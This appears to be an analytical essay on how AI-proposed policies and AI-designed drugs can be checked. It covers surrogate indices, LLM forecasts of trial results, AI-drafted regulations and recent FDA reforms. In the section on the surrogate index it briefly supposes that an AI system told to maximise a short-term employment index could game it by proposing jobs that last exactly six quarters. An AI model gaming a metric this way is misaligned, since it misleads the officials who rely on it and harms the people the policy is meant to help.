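A government can repeal a policy more easily than a company can recover a chemical from a river, but it may take years to find out whether the policy should be repealed. Published field tests of AI-proposed policies still seem to be rare. Most of the evidence comes from policies that people designed and from tests of whether AI can forecast the effects of those policies.

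### Why policies are slow to check

In the late 1980s California ran a randomised trial of GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients find work. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses nine years of the trial's records. In Riverside County, GAIN raised the employment rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first year and a half, but by only 6.4 points over nine years. Officials who judged the programme on the early figure would have overstated its average effect over nine years by more than 80%.

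Results also differ between places. Riverside County, which urged people to take any job they could find, became known for the largest gains in earnings. Other counties put more weight on training. A review of 56 randomised US studies, published by Anthropic, found that offering people a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points on average. A government that copied GAIN because of Riverside's results could easily be disappointed.

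People adapt to policies too. If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers may start teaching to the test. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at scale. For example, a programme that helps a few people get jobs may do so partly at the expense of other applicants, which matters more when the programme covers a whole country.

Finally, a national law often has no control group, because it usually applies to everyone on the same day. Researchers can sometimes build a comparison group from existing records. Social Finance describes a project that uses census and tax data to match people in job training with similar people who had none. Social Finance says the method's estimates are as reliable as those from randomised trials. But the method needs similar people whom the policy didn't reach, so it can't be used for a law that covers everyone.

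### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues propose a way to estimate long-run effects sooner, by combining several early outcomes into one prediction:

1. Take older records that contain both early and long-run outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the early ones and from people's backgrounds.
2. Run a trial of the new policy for long enough to measure the early outcomes, and use the formula to predict each participant's long-run outcome.
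3. Compare the average predictions in the two groups.

The predicted long-run outcome is the surrogate index, and the estimate is:

long-run effect = average index with the policy − average index without it

Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes raise the graduation rate. In past records, the graduation rate was 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by five points and reading scores by three, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6, or 3.8 percentage points.

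The method rests on three assumptions:

- The groups with and without the policy are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- The policy affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a set of measures instead of one.
- The early outcomes predict the long-run outcome in the same way in the older records and in the new trial.

Several early measures make the second assumption more plausible, because each may capture a route that the others miss. But as with drugs, researchers can't test the second or third assumption without the trial's long-run outcomes.

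To test the index, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run outcomes of the 5,445 people in the Riverside trial. They fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in three other counties, then applied it to Riverside's early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The true nine-year effect on employment was 6.4 points.

| Early data used | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
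| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true effect, seven and a half years early. With three quarters, the estimate would have been a third too low. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had all nine years of data.

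The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the programme may have affected employment in ways that the early measures missed, the same six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall to a 12.4-point rise. The third assumption failed a statistical test, though the discrepancy was only about one point. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have predicted the long-run effects of many similar programmes. The library would help most with another job-training scheme and least with a policy unlike any it contains. Regulators face the same difficulty with a drug that has a new mechanism.

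### When the index misleads

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the index on nine long-running trials in development economics. On average the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, so a government that relied on it would have been somewhat too pessimistic. The underestimate probably arose because some important early measures were missing and the formulas predicted imperfectly. The index's estimates were more precise than those based on the trials' actual long-run outcomes, with standard errors about half as large.

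Another problem, hidden causes, can make the index too optimistic. Ambitious people, for example, may both find work quickly and keep it for years. The formula would then attribute ambition's effect to the early job and overstate the value of pushing everyone into work quickly. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of such causes, and Margueritte and colleagues point out that randomising the policy doesn't remove them. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to correct for them, but it requires further assumptions.

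Later help can have a similar effect. If children who did well in preschool went on to get extra tutoring, their adult earnings reflect both the tutoring and their early progress, but the formula attributes the whole gain to their early scores. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that an index built on such records tends to exaggerate the effect of a new programme.

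The most serious risk with AI is that it may search for policies that score well on the index. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements, where clicks predict purchases if the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Similarly, an AI system told to maximise an index based on six quarters of employment might propose subsidising temporary jobs that last exactly six quarters, which would score very well even though the jobs would then disappear.

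### Can AI forecast what a trial will find?

If AI could predict a policy's effects accurately enough, governments might need fewer field tests. Studies from 2024 gave encouraging evidence that it could predict the direction of effects. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large behavioural experiment correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

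*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 published field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Like most early tests, this one used published experiments, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) largely avoided that problem. Vivalt gave six AI models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked the models to forecast the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, all first released in 2026 and after the model's training cut-off. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May. The errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome.

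| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | Not reported | Not reported | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than either simple rule, and its mean squared error was about half that of a "no effect" forecast. The models' uncertainty estimates were also good. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 75% to 83% of them, and errors were larger where the ranges were wider. Governments could therefore use the forecasts to decide which policies most need a trial.

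The forecasts are less able to replace the trial. For a yes-or-no outcome that is true of half the group, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points, roughly the average effect of offering someone job training. An error of that size could make a training programme with no effect look as effective as an average one.

Vivalt acknowledges that her sample may be unusually easy to forecast, since it includes only well-documented studies whose results closely matched the registered plans. The policies were also ones that researchers had thought worth testing. If a government instead chose the policy with the best forecast from thousands generated by AI, that forecast would probably be too high because of the winner's curse.

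### Simulated people

Some researchers ask a model to play each participant instead of forecasting the overall result. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) did this for two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In the part of the Swedish trial held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

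Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own data made their estimates look much more sensible, at 1.6 to 2.8 points. But the raw effect in that fifth was 1.6 points, so the models had mostly copied it. Across all the Swedish treatments, their errors were no smaller than those of a forecast of no effect. The trials were too noisy, particularly in Ghana, to distinguish a good forecaster from a useless one, so this result doesn't prove that the models learned nothing.

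Simulated answers can also be realistic without accurately predicting an intervention's effects, so realism can be a poor surrogate for accuracy. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three AI models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors on the effects of the interventions were about twice as large. When the researchers chose the instructions that produced the most realistic answers, the errors on the effects grew in eight of nine cases.

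The errors were worst for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. Belief in climate change and action on it were only weakly correlated among real participants (0.11), but more strongly among simulated ones (0.39). This is a particular concern for policy, which usually aims to change behaviour.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had more success predicting the direction of effects. The paper simulated groups that discussed foreign-policy decisions, and the simulations matched the direction of the human results in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The human experiments were published in 2022, so the main model, GPT-4o, could have learned about them in training.

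All three studies used small or fairly old models, so they provide little evidence about what the best systems of late 2026 could do. Vivalt's results are better evidence about those systems, though they come from a different method.

### How far early results overstate

Forecasts based on published research may also repeat its exaggerations. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compared academic trials of "nudges", such as reminder letters and simpler forms, with 126 trials run by two large government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government ones. For a letter sent to 100,000 people, that is the difference between 8,700 extra responses and 1,400.

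The two sets of trials tested different nudges, so the gap between their results does not measure how much any one policy weakened when a government adopted it. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of the academic trials. Small trials produce some very large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges.

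DellaVigna and Linos had access to all of the nudge units' trials, including the disappointing ones, so their analysis avoided selective publication. A government that tests AI-proposed policies would need equally complete records to know how much to discount a promising early result.

### Rules that AI drafts

Governments have begun to use AI to write rules, though officials may still choose the policy and ask AI only for the text. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

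At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Staff would do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading. The sample document appeared to lack the text that would actually become law. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

Faster drafting could be harmless or even helpful, because much of a regulatory document is routine and staff could spend the time they save on the difficult parts. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes in rules about aircraft, pipelines and trains.

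The planned checks also focused on the text, with staff correcting the draft and the White House reviewing it. Federal rules normally go through public comment as well, and courts can strike down a rule whose reasoning is inadequate. None of these steps measures whether accidents fall after the rule takes effect. Rules written by people have the same gap, but it matters more if AI greatly increases the number of rules.

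Elsewhere, even the text of AI-proposed policies has received little scrutiny. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters before a councillor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan, under which AI would track the effects of laws through court rulings and other public data, and suggest changes. This plan at least includes a check on results, but without a control group the system could easily attribute the effects of an economic boom to a new law.

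### Sunset clauses, pilots and staged rollouts

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the default under accelerated approval, where a drug stays on the market until someone removes it. In the earlier model of early approval, a law can be worth trying at lower odds of success if failures end sooner.

But an expiry date doesn't produce evidence about whether a law works, and legislators can renew the law without any. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, after long debate but without anything like a controlled test.

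The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did come with a required study. Researchers concluded that the ban's effects on gun violence might be too small to measure reliably, and Congress let it expire in 2004, probably more because of politics than because of the study. Two famous laws are too few to show how often legislatures evaluate an expiring law before deciding whether to renew it, but they show that a deadline doesn't guarantee a useful answer about whether the law worked.

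A pilot can supply the missing evidence if it has a control group. GAIN had one, so researchers could still learn from it decades later. A pilot in one enthusiastic town with no comparison group is more like the uncontrolled trial that misled the FDA about lurbinectedin.

A staged rollout can work as well as a pilot if officials choose at random who goes first. Mexico did this with Progresa, which paid poor families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. Of 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in 1998 and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Until then, researchers could compare the two groups, and they found that school enrolment rose. The evaluation didn't require refusing anyone the programme permanently, and a limited budget would have made some villages wait anyway. The comparison became much weaker once the second group joined, so it measured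 the effect on enrolment better than the effect on children's earnings as adults.

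## Rule changes and proposals: faster checking or weaker proof

Some recent proposals to speed up drug testing would cut waiting time without weakening the evidence, much as a government can phase in a new policy at random and still learn whether it works. Others would require less evidence from companies. The FDA has proposed changes of both kinds since 2025.

| FDA measure | Announced | What changes | Main effect |
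| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time trial monitoring | April 2026 | Officials see results while a trial is running | Faster checking |
| Pilot for first human trials | September 2026 | Officials review an application in parts, as the company finishes them | Faster checking |
| One pivotal trial by default | February 2026 | One main trial plus supporting evidence can replace two main trials | Less proof, in many cases |
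| Plausible mechanism framework | February 2026 | Some treatments for tiny groups of patients need no randomised trial | Less proof, often because a trial is impossible |
| Guidance on AI models | January 2025 | Companies justify a model for a stated use | Either, depending on the use |

The FDA's overview of its 2026 measures lists no separate approval route for AI-designed drugs. These drugs have to meet the same standard as other drugs, so these general changes are the ones that affect them.

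### Watching trials as they run

Companies usually collect a trial's results from hospitals, analyse them and only then send them to the FDA. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that would send it selected results as they arrive. AstraZeneca's is a phase 2 trial of a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's is a phase 1b trial of one for small cell lung cancer. The agency had already received and checked some of AstraZeneca's data. It planned to choose participants for a wider pilot in August, and hopes eventually to remove most of the pause between one trial phase and the next.

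Reducing administrative delays could shorten drug development by years. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told reporters that 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time", mostly paperwork, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 8.3 years. If Makary's figure applies to that period, removing all the dead time would save about 3.7 years without lowering the standard of proof. That is an upper limit based on an official's estimate of what his own initiative could achieve. Faster reporting also can't shorten the time it takes to see whether patients live longer.

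The main risk is that officials will act on early results that don't last. If researchers test a useless drug once at the usual threshold, it has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If they test it five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 7%. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each test, but they have to plan the tests in advance. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from June, counts keeping interim results confidential as part of running a trial well.

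People in industry and universities asked the FDA to set specific metrics and goals for its AI pilot, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. One useful metric would be how often officials' early impression of a drug matched the final result.

### Reaching the first patient sooner

Before a company can test a new drug in people, it must send the FDA an application that describes how it makes the drug, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and its plan for the trial. The agency normally waits for the complete application and then has 30 days to object. Under the pilot that the FDA (2026) launched in September, a research institution helps the company prepare the application, and officials review each part when it is ready. This should help them find problems earlier and put fewer trials on hold.

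The FDA says the institutions can include contract research organisations. These firms depend on drug companies for business, so the pilot's conflict-of-interest rules could matter a good deal. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot* reports that drug industry groups have asked for clearer guidance on what the institutions are supposed to do.

Other early-stage changes do reduce what companies submit. The FDA believes that some companies have been sending more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that stopping this could save them six to 12 months. It also wants computer models to help set the first human dose, and AI models and miniature human organs on chips to replace some animal tests. These methods would weaken the evidence only if they predict harm to people less well than animal tests, which are also imperfect. A bad prediction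 would mainly endanger the few volunteers in the first trial, whom doctors watch closely.

The pilot would let more AI-designed drugs reach phase 1 sooner, but it adds no capacity for the large trials that come later, so the backlog may move to those trials. Earlier human testing would still be valuable if it exposed more of the failures before the large trials began.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

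The FDA has traditionally expected two pivotal trials, the main trials that establish whether a drug works. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one would now normally be enough if other evidence supported it. That evidence could come from related diseases, similar drugs or studies of the drug's mechanism. Both officials have since left their posts, but the agency detailed the policy in its June draft.

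Prasad and Makary acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial but about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that the difference matters less today because companies seldom test a drug without good biological reasons to expect it to work.

How much it matters depends on the share of drugs that work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't.

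| Share that work | Trials required | Effective drugs passed | Useless drugs passed | Chance that a passing drug works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | One | 240 | About 18 | 93% |
| 30% | Two | 192 | Fewer than 1 | 99.8% |
| 2% | One | 16 | About 25 | 40% |
| 2% | Two | About 13 | Fewer than 1 | 95% |

If 30% of candidate drugs work, dropping the second trial lets through 48 more effective drugs and about 17 more useless ones, which could be worthwhile for a serious disease. If only 2% work, it lets through three more effective drugs and about 24 more useless ones. The same rule could therefore be sensible now but a mistake later if AI filled trials with weaker candidates.

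In the draft guidance, the FDA warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when a drug's chance of working is low, perhaps because scientists don't understand the disease well. In the example above, for 95% of the drugs that pass to be ones that work, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.8% if 30% of tested drugs work, but 0.09% if only 2% do. The agency would also consider a looser threshold for severe diseases without good treatments, much as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat proposed.

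It is hard to agree in advance on a drug's odds of success, since every company will argue that its own drug has good odds. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests asking the FDA for examples of when it would be stricter or more lenient. For an AI-designed drug, one starting point would be the trial results of earlier candidates from the same system, including any the company quietly dropped.

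Opinions differ on the FDA's shift to requiring a single pivotal trial for most drugs. "Two independently conducted trials obviously increases your confidence," said Jeff Allen, who heads the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the change. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies once had to justify leaving it out.

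Prasad and Makary reply that two trials with the same flaw can both mislead, and that officials can examine one trial more carefully. They add that most cancer approvals already relied on a single trial. They cite estimates that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so requiring one fewer would save companies money. It may save them less time, because companies often run the two trials at the same time.

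The policy doesn't make surrogates easier to use. Prasad and Makary list surrogate outcomes among the reasons to ask for more than one trial, and the draft prefers clinical endpoints where they are feasible. Arnold & Porter ask whether the FDA is becoming less willing to grant accelerated approval. The preference for clinical endpoints seems right, because a single trial that counted deaths exposed encainide's harm, while a second trial of how well it suppressed extra heartbeats would have found the same misleading success.

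The rules on supporting evidence favour AI-designed drugs with familiar targets. A drug like zasocitinib could draw on trials of an approved drug that blocks the same protein, while rentosertib has no such predecessor. Companies might respond by using their AI systems on targets that others have already proved. The FDA could also repeat what happened with the Duchenne drugs, where one unconfirmed approval became a precedent for the next. It could avoid this by counting only related drugs with established clinical benefit as supporting evidence.

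### When a randomised trial is impossible

Some treatments suit too few patients for a normal trial. OpenAI mentions an infant for whom researchers developed a personalised gene-editing therapy in six months. In February 2026 the FDA issued a draft framework for such treatments, covering gene editing and RNA-based therapies for genetic conditions with a known cause (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026).

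Makary and Prasad had outlined the idea in 2025, according to Arnold & Porter. Under their proposal, scientists should understand the disease well, and the treatment should act on its underlying cause. Doctors should then show that the treatment reached its target and that patients did better than the usual course of the disease would predict.

This is weaker proof than a randomised trial, but the realistic alternative is often no treatment. The evidence can also be convincing if untreated patients reliably get worse. It would be much less convincing for a common disease with several possible causes, such as Alzheimer's, where aducanumab cleared amyloid without reliably slowing decline.

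### Judging an AI model for a stated use

By January 2025 the FDA had received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components. That month it published a draft guidance on how to judge the AI models used in such submissions, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance applies when a model produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs.

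A company has to show that the model is credible for one particular use. The process has seven steps, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define exactly what the model will do.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to test its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
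7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model picks which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If nobody checks its choices, a mistake could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. It would need less evidence for a model that measures how full each vial is if staff also weigh samples from every batch.

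Tying credibility to one use guards against the common mistake of treating accuracy on one task as evidence of accuracy on another. Li and Ji found that language models could imitate individual survey answers well and still get the effects of interventions wrong. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts which cancer patients will die soonest may be unable to predict whether a drug would help them. The framework can therefore speed up checking when a model has passed a test relevant to its intended use, but it would weaken the proof if officials accepted a test of something else.

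### Surrogates built by AI

AI can improve how researchers measure an existing surrogate. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, for use in trials of a liver disease, as OpenAI notes. The tool helps pathologists score liver tissue samples for fat, inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so more consistent scoring could make trials smaller or more reliable. But the tool can't make the tissue score a better predictor of liver failure or death.

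A more ambitious use is to train a model to predict the outcome and treat its prediction as a new surrogate. This is Athey and colleagues' surrogate index with a far more flexible formula, which could predict survival from raw images and blood tests taken after, say, three months.

Such a model could make trials shorter and smaller. If a survival trial takes four years, a reliable prediction at three months would give the answer almost four years sooner. Trials could also enroll fewer patients, because predictions vary less than actual outcomes. In Bernard and colleagues' tests of the surrogate index, standard errors were about half as large as those based on actual outcomes. An ordinary trial would need roughly four times as many people to match that precision, though a precise estimate can still be wrong.

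Validation is hard because researchers have to test the model on whole trials that it hasn't seen. If they only hold back some patients from each trial, the model can do well by using differences in patients' initial health. Testing on whole trials makes the number of trials the relevant sample size. The FDA's study of lung cancer surrogates had 9,285 patients but only 13 trials, which gives a model 13 treatment effects to learn from. A flexible model could fit all of them perfectly and still make bad predictions for a new trial. Access to data from many more completed trials would help, including the failed trials that companies seldom publicise.

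The hardest test is to leave an entire class of drugs out of the training data, then check the model's predictions for that class. A model trained only on chemotherapy trials would probably have underestimated the benefit of checkpoint inhibitors, which can lengthen survival while barely delaying progression.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. As in the surrogate paradox, a model could predict longer survival for a drug that shrinks tumours but has fatal side effects. However much computing power it had, the model could predict those deaths only if earlier drugs had caused similar damage and that damage appeared in the early data.

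Using AI to design drugs makes the problem worse. If a company picks the molecule with the best predicted survival, that prediction is likely to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Models trained on the same data may also share the same errors.

AI-built surrogates seem most useful for choosing which drugs to test and for detecting failures early. They could also support accelerated approval for a new drug in a well-studied class while a survival trial continues. For a drug with a new mechanism, that trial would provide the first evidence on whether the surrogate predicts survival.

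### More capacity or more selective proof

OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in faster AI-driven research, doesn't ask for a lower standard of approval in its April 2026 report. It points out that the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, while the average clinical trial programme lengthened from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. By its account, the delay is therefore mostly in testing. It wants governments to:

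- make medical and scientific data easier to use, with privacy protections
- give universities and other research institutions access to advanced AI
- expand automated laboratories, drug manufacturing and clinical trial capacity
- train scientists to work with AI

The second request would also create customers for OpenAI, but the third addresses the backlog directly. The report cites one estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20% by improving trial design and speeding up recruitment.

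Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center in August 2026, would also change what evidence regulators require. They want regulators to state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. Regulators should then accept laboratory data, a validated model or a small targeted study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial only if nothing else can. They also want reviewers to be able to see a model's training data, assumptions and known failures.

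This is a good rule for removing tests that only repeat what scientists already know. It is harder to apply to harms that nobody has thought of. The researchers who approved drugs to suppress extra heartbeats would have listed whether the drugs did that, but might have left out whether they killed people. To catch such harms, regulators could keep one broad requirement, such as counting deaths from any cause, even when no specific worry justifies it.

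In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, drew lessons from the FDA for regulating AI systems. Two of its points also apply to what those systems propose. A regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, and the need for approval forces companies to produce information that nobody would otherwise have. Makena and aducanumab support both points. Removing Makena took years once it was on sale, and the trial that might have settled aducanumab's value ended when Biogen gave up on the drug.

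### Approval on safety alone

A more radical proposal is to let companies sell any drug that is safe and leave patients and doctors to judge whether it works. The United States had roughly this system from 1938 to 1962, when Congress began to require proof of effectiveness. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. But other causes may explain part of the fall, including stricter safety testing after the thalidomide disaster.

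The earlier model of early approval shows why the idea is attractive. If safety tests could show that a drug's yearly harm was a hundredth of its possible benefit, instead of a quarter, the break-even chance would fall from 25% to about 1%. Almost any plausible drug would then be worth trying, and having many more AI-designed candidates would be good news even if most did nothing.

The weakness of approving drugs on safety alone is that small trials can't show that a drug is safe enough. If none of 100 volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 of every 100,000 people who take the drug. Heart attack survivors often die even without taking a harmful drug, so CAST needed a placebo group and 1,455 patients to reveal that two heart drugs were killing people. A trial large enough to rule out extra deaths will often show whether the drug works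 too, so skipping proof of effectiveness saves little.

Safety is also hard to judge by itself. Every drug has side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. Many chemotherapy drugs save lives but would fail a test of safety alone.

After the law changed in 1962, the government reviewed the drugs that had entered the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had completed action on 3,443 products and found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective. About two thirds of the products worked, which is better than critics of the old system might expect, but patients had been paying for the ineffective ones for decades.

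Many patients with severe diseases have told the FDA that they would accept less certainty to get treatment earlier. But if drugs were approved on safety alone, patients who would rather wait for proof that a drug works might not get it, because companies would have less reason to run the trials that test this.

Insurers would object for a different reason. They would have to decide which drugs to cover with less evidence than the FDA has now, and each might decide differently. Premiums would rise if insurers paid for every safe drug, including those that don't work, but if they refused, only patients with money could afford the new drugs. Montana is trying something close to this proposal on a small scale, with a 2025 law that lets licensed clinics offer treatments that have completed only phase 1.

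### Which drug safeguards could transfer

The safeguards around early use of drugs could apply to other AI-generated discoveries, but usually with a different enforcer.

| Safeguard | Treatments | Materials | Policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check under way before release | FDA | EPA for some chemicals; otherwise the buyer | Whoever funds the policy |
| Deadline | FDA | EPA order or purchase contract | Funder or public auditor |
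| Expiry | FDA, if Congress changed the law | Contract or permit | Legislature |
| Limited use | FDA and insurers | Limits on amount or type of product | Pilot areas or a staged rollout |
| Plain labelling | FDA | Supplier and database owner | Government department |
| Lower price until confirmed | Insurers | Buyer | Funder, through partial funding |

Requiring a check to be under way before release is probably the most valuable safeguard, because the check starts before anyone has a reason to delay it. The FDA has had this power over drugs since the 2022 reform. When the EPA reviews a new chemical, it can require further tests once production reaches a set volume. For most other properties of a material, only a large buyer is in a position to insist on testing. A carmaker, for example, can refuse a new battery compound until tests of how it ages have begun.

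Policies can have the same safeguard if funding depends on it. A US programme created in 2010 pays for trained staff to visit families with young children. States can spend up to a quarter of their grants on promising models that lack strong evidence, if they evaluate those models rigorously. A similar rule would let governments try AI-proposed programmes with limited spending while gathering evidence on them.

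A deadline for a confirmatory trial has little force if nothing happens when a company misses it, as the record of late trials shows. A stronger rule would deny a company further provisional approvals while one of its earlier trials is overdue through its own fault. This would matter more as AI makes candidates easier to produce, because a company could add new drugs only as fast as it finished checking old ones. If the discovery is a policy rather than a drug, an auditor can publicise a missed evaluation but usually can't force a legislature to act on it.

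Accelerated approval doesn't expire, so a drug that fails stays approved until someone removes it. The European Union's conditional approvals expire after one year unless renewed. In the earlier model, assuming moderate harm, replacing a nine-year delay in withdrawal with automatic expiry would cut the break-even chance from 50% to 20%.

Officials can still keep extending an expiry date. In 2015 Japan gave five-year approval to HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for heart failure. It later extended the period to eight years, and in 2024 a government panel concluded that the product had not been shown to work. Under a strict limit, however, patients could lose an effective drug just because its trial is slow. A reasonable compromise would allow extensions only while the trial is meeting its enrolment targets. Expiry dates also suit policies if the sunset clause comes with an evaluation, but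 they do not protect against a persistent chemical that is already in a river.

Limiting early use of a discovery reduces the harm if it fails. Regulators can limit a drug's approval to the patients with the most to gain, but American doctors can legally prescribe it to others, so in practice insurers do much of the enforcement. The FDA can also let a doctor give an experimental drug to a single patient. OpenAI describes a company, Valius, that used ChatGPT to help analyse 15 clients' tumours and found possible treatments for all of them. Four of those clients were already using the single-patient route. Such small-scale use endangers few people, but doctors learn little from it unless someone collects the results, including the failures.

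A government could limit how much of a material a company makes, or allow the material only in sealed products that the maker takes back. It could restrict an untested policy to a few randomly chosen districts, which would also provide a comparison group for evaluating the policy.

Doctors can see from the label of a drug with accelerated approval that its continued approval may depend on a later trial. Materials databases could cheaply and easily adopt similar labels by marking each compound as calculated, made or tested for its intended use. A government could publish the forecast for an AI-proposed policy with a record of the model's past errors. But a warning protects only people who can refuse, such as a patient who can choose another drug. It doesn't protect a family living downstream of a factory or a taxpayer subject to a new law.

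**A lower price until confirmation.** This changes a company's incentives more directly. Suppose insurers pay a drug's full price only after the confirmatory trial succeeds, and take a discount of d until then. If the sales volume stays the same, a company gains from getting the answer a year sooner when:

chance of success > 1 − d

A company that already receives the full price never gains from a faster answer. With a 50% discount, it gains on average if the drug is more likely than not to succeed. The earlier drug had $200 million in annual sales and a 60% chance of success. At half price, an early answer has a 60% chance of adding $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $100 million, for an expected gain of $20 million. A company whose drug had a 30% chance of success would still prefer to wait, so weak drugs would need a deadline as well.

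A discount would also reduce the early income that helps small companies pay for trials. Insurers could return the difference if the trial succeeded, which would preserve the reward for a good drug, but the company would still be short of cash during the trial. England's Cancer Drugs Fund uses a related approach, paying for promising drugs at a confidential discount while doctors gather more evidence. A contract for a new material could similarly let the buyer withhold part of the payment until the material has lasted for an agreed period in use. For a policy, the funder could hold back part of a programme's budget until the evaluation is published.
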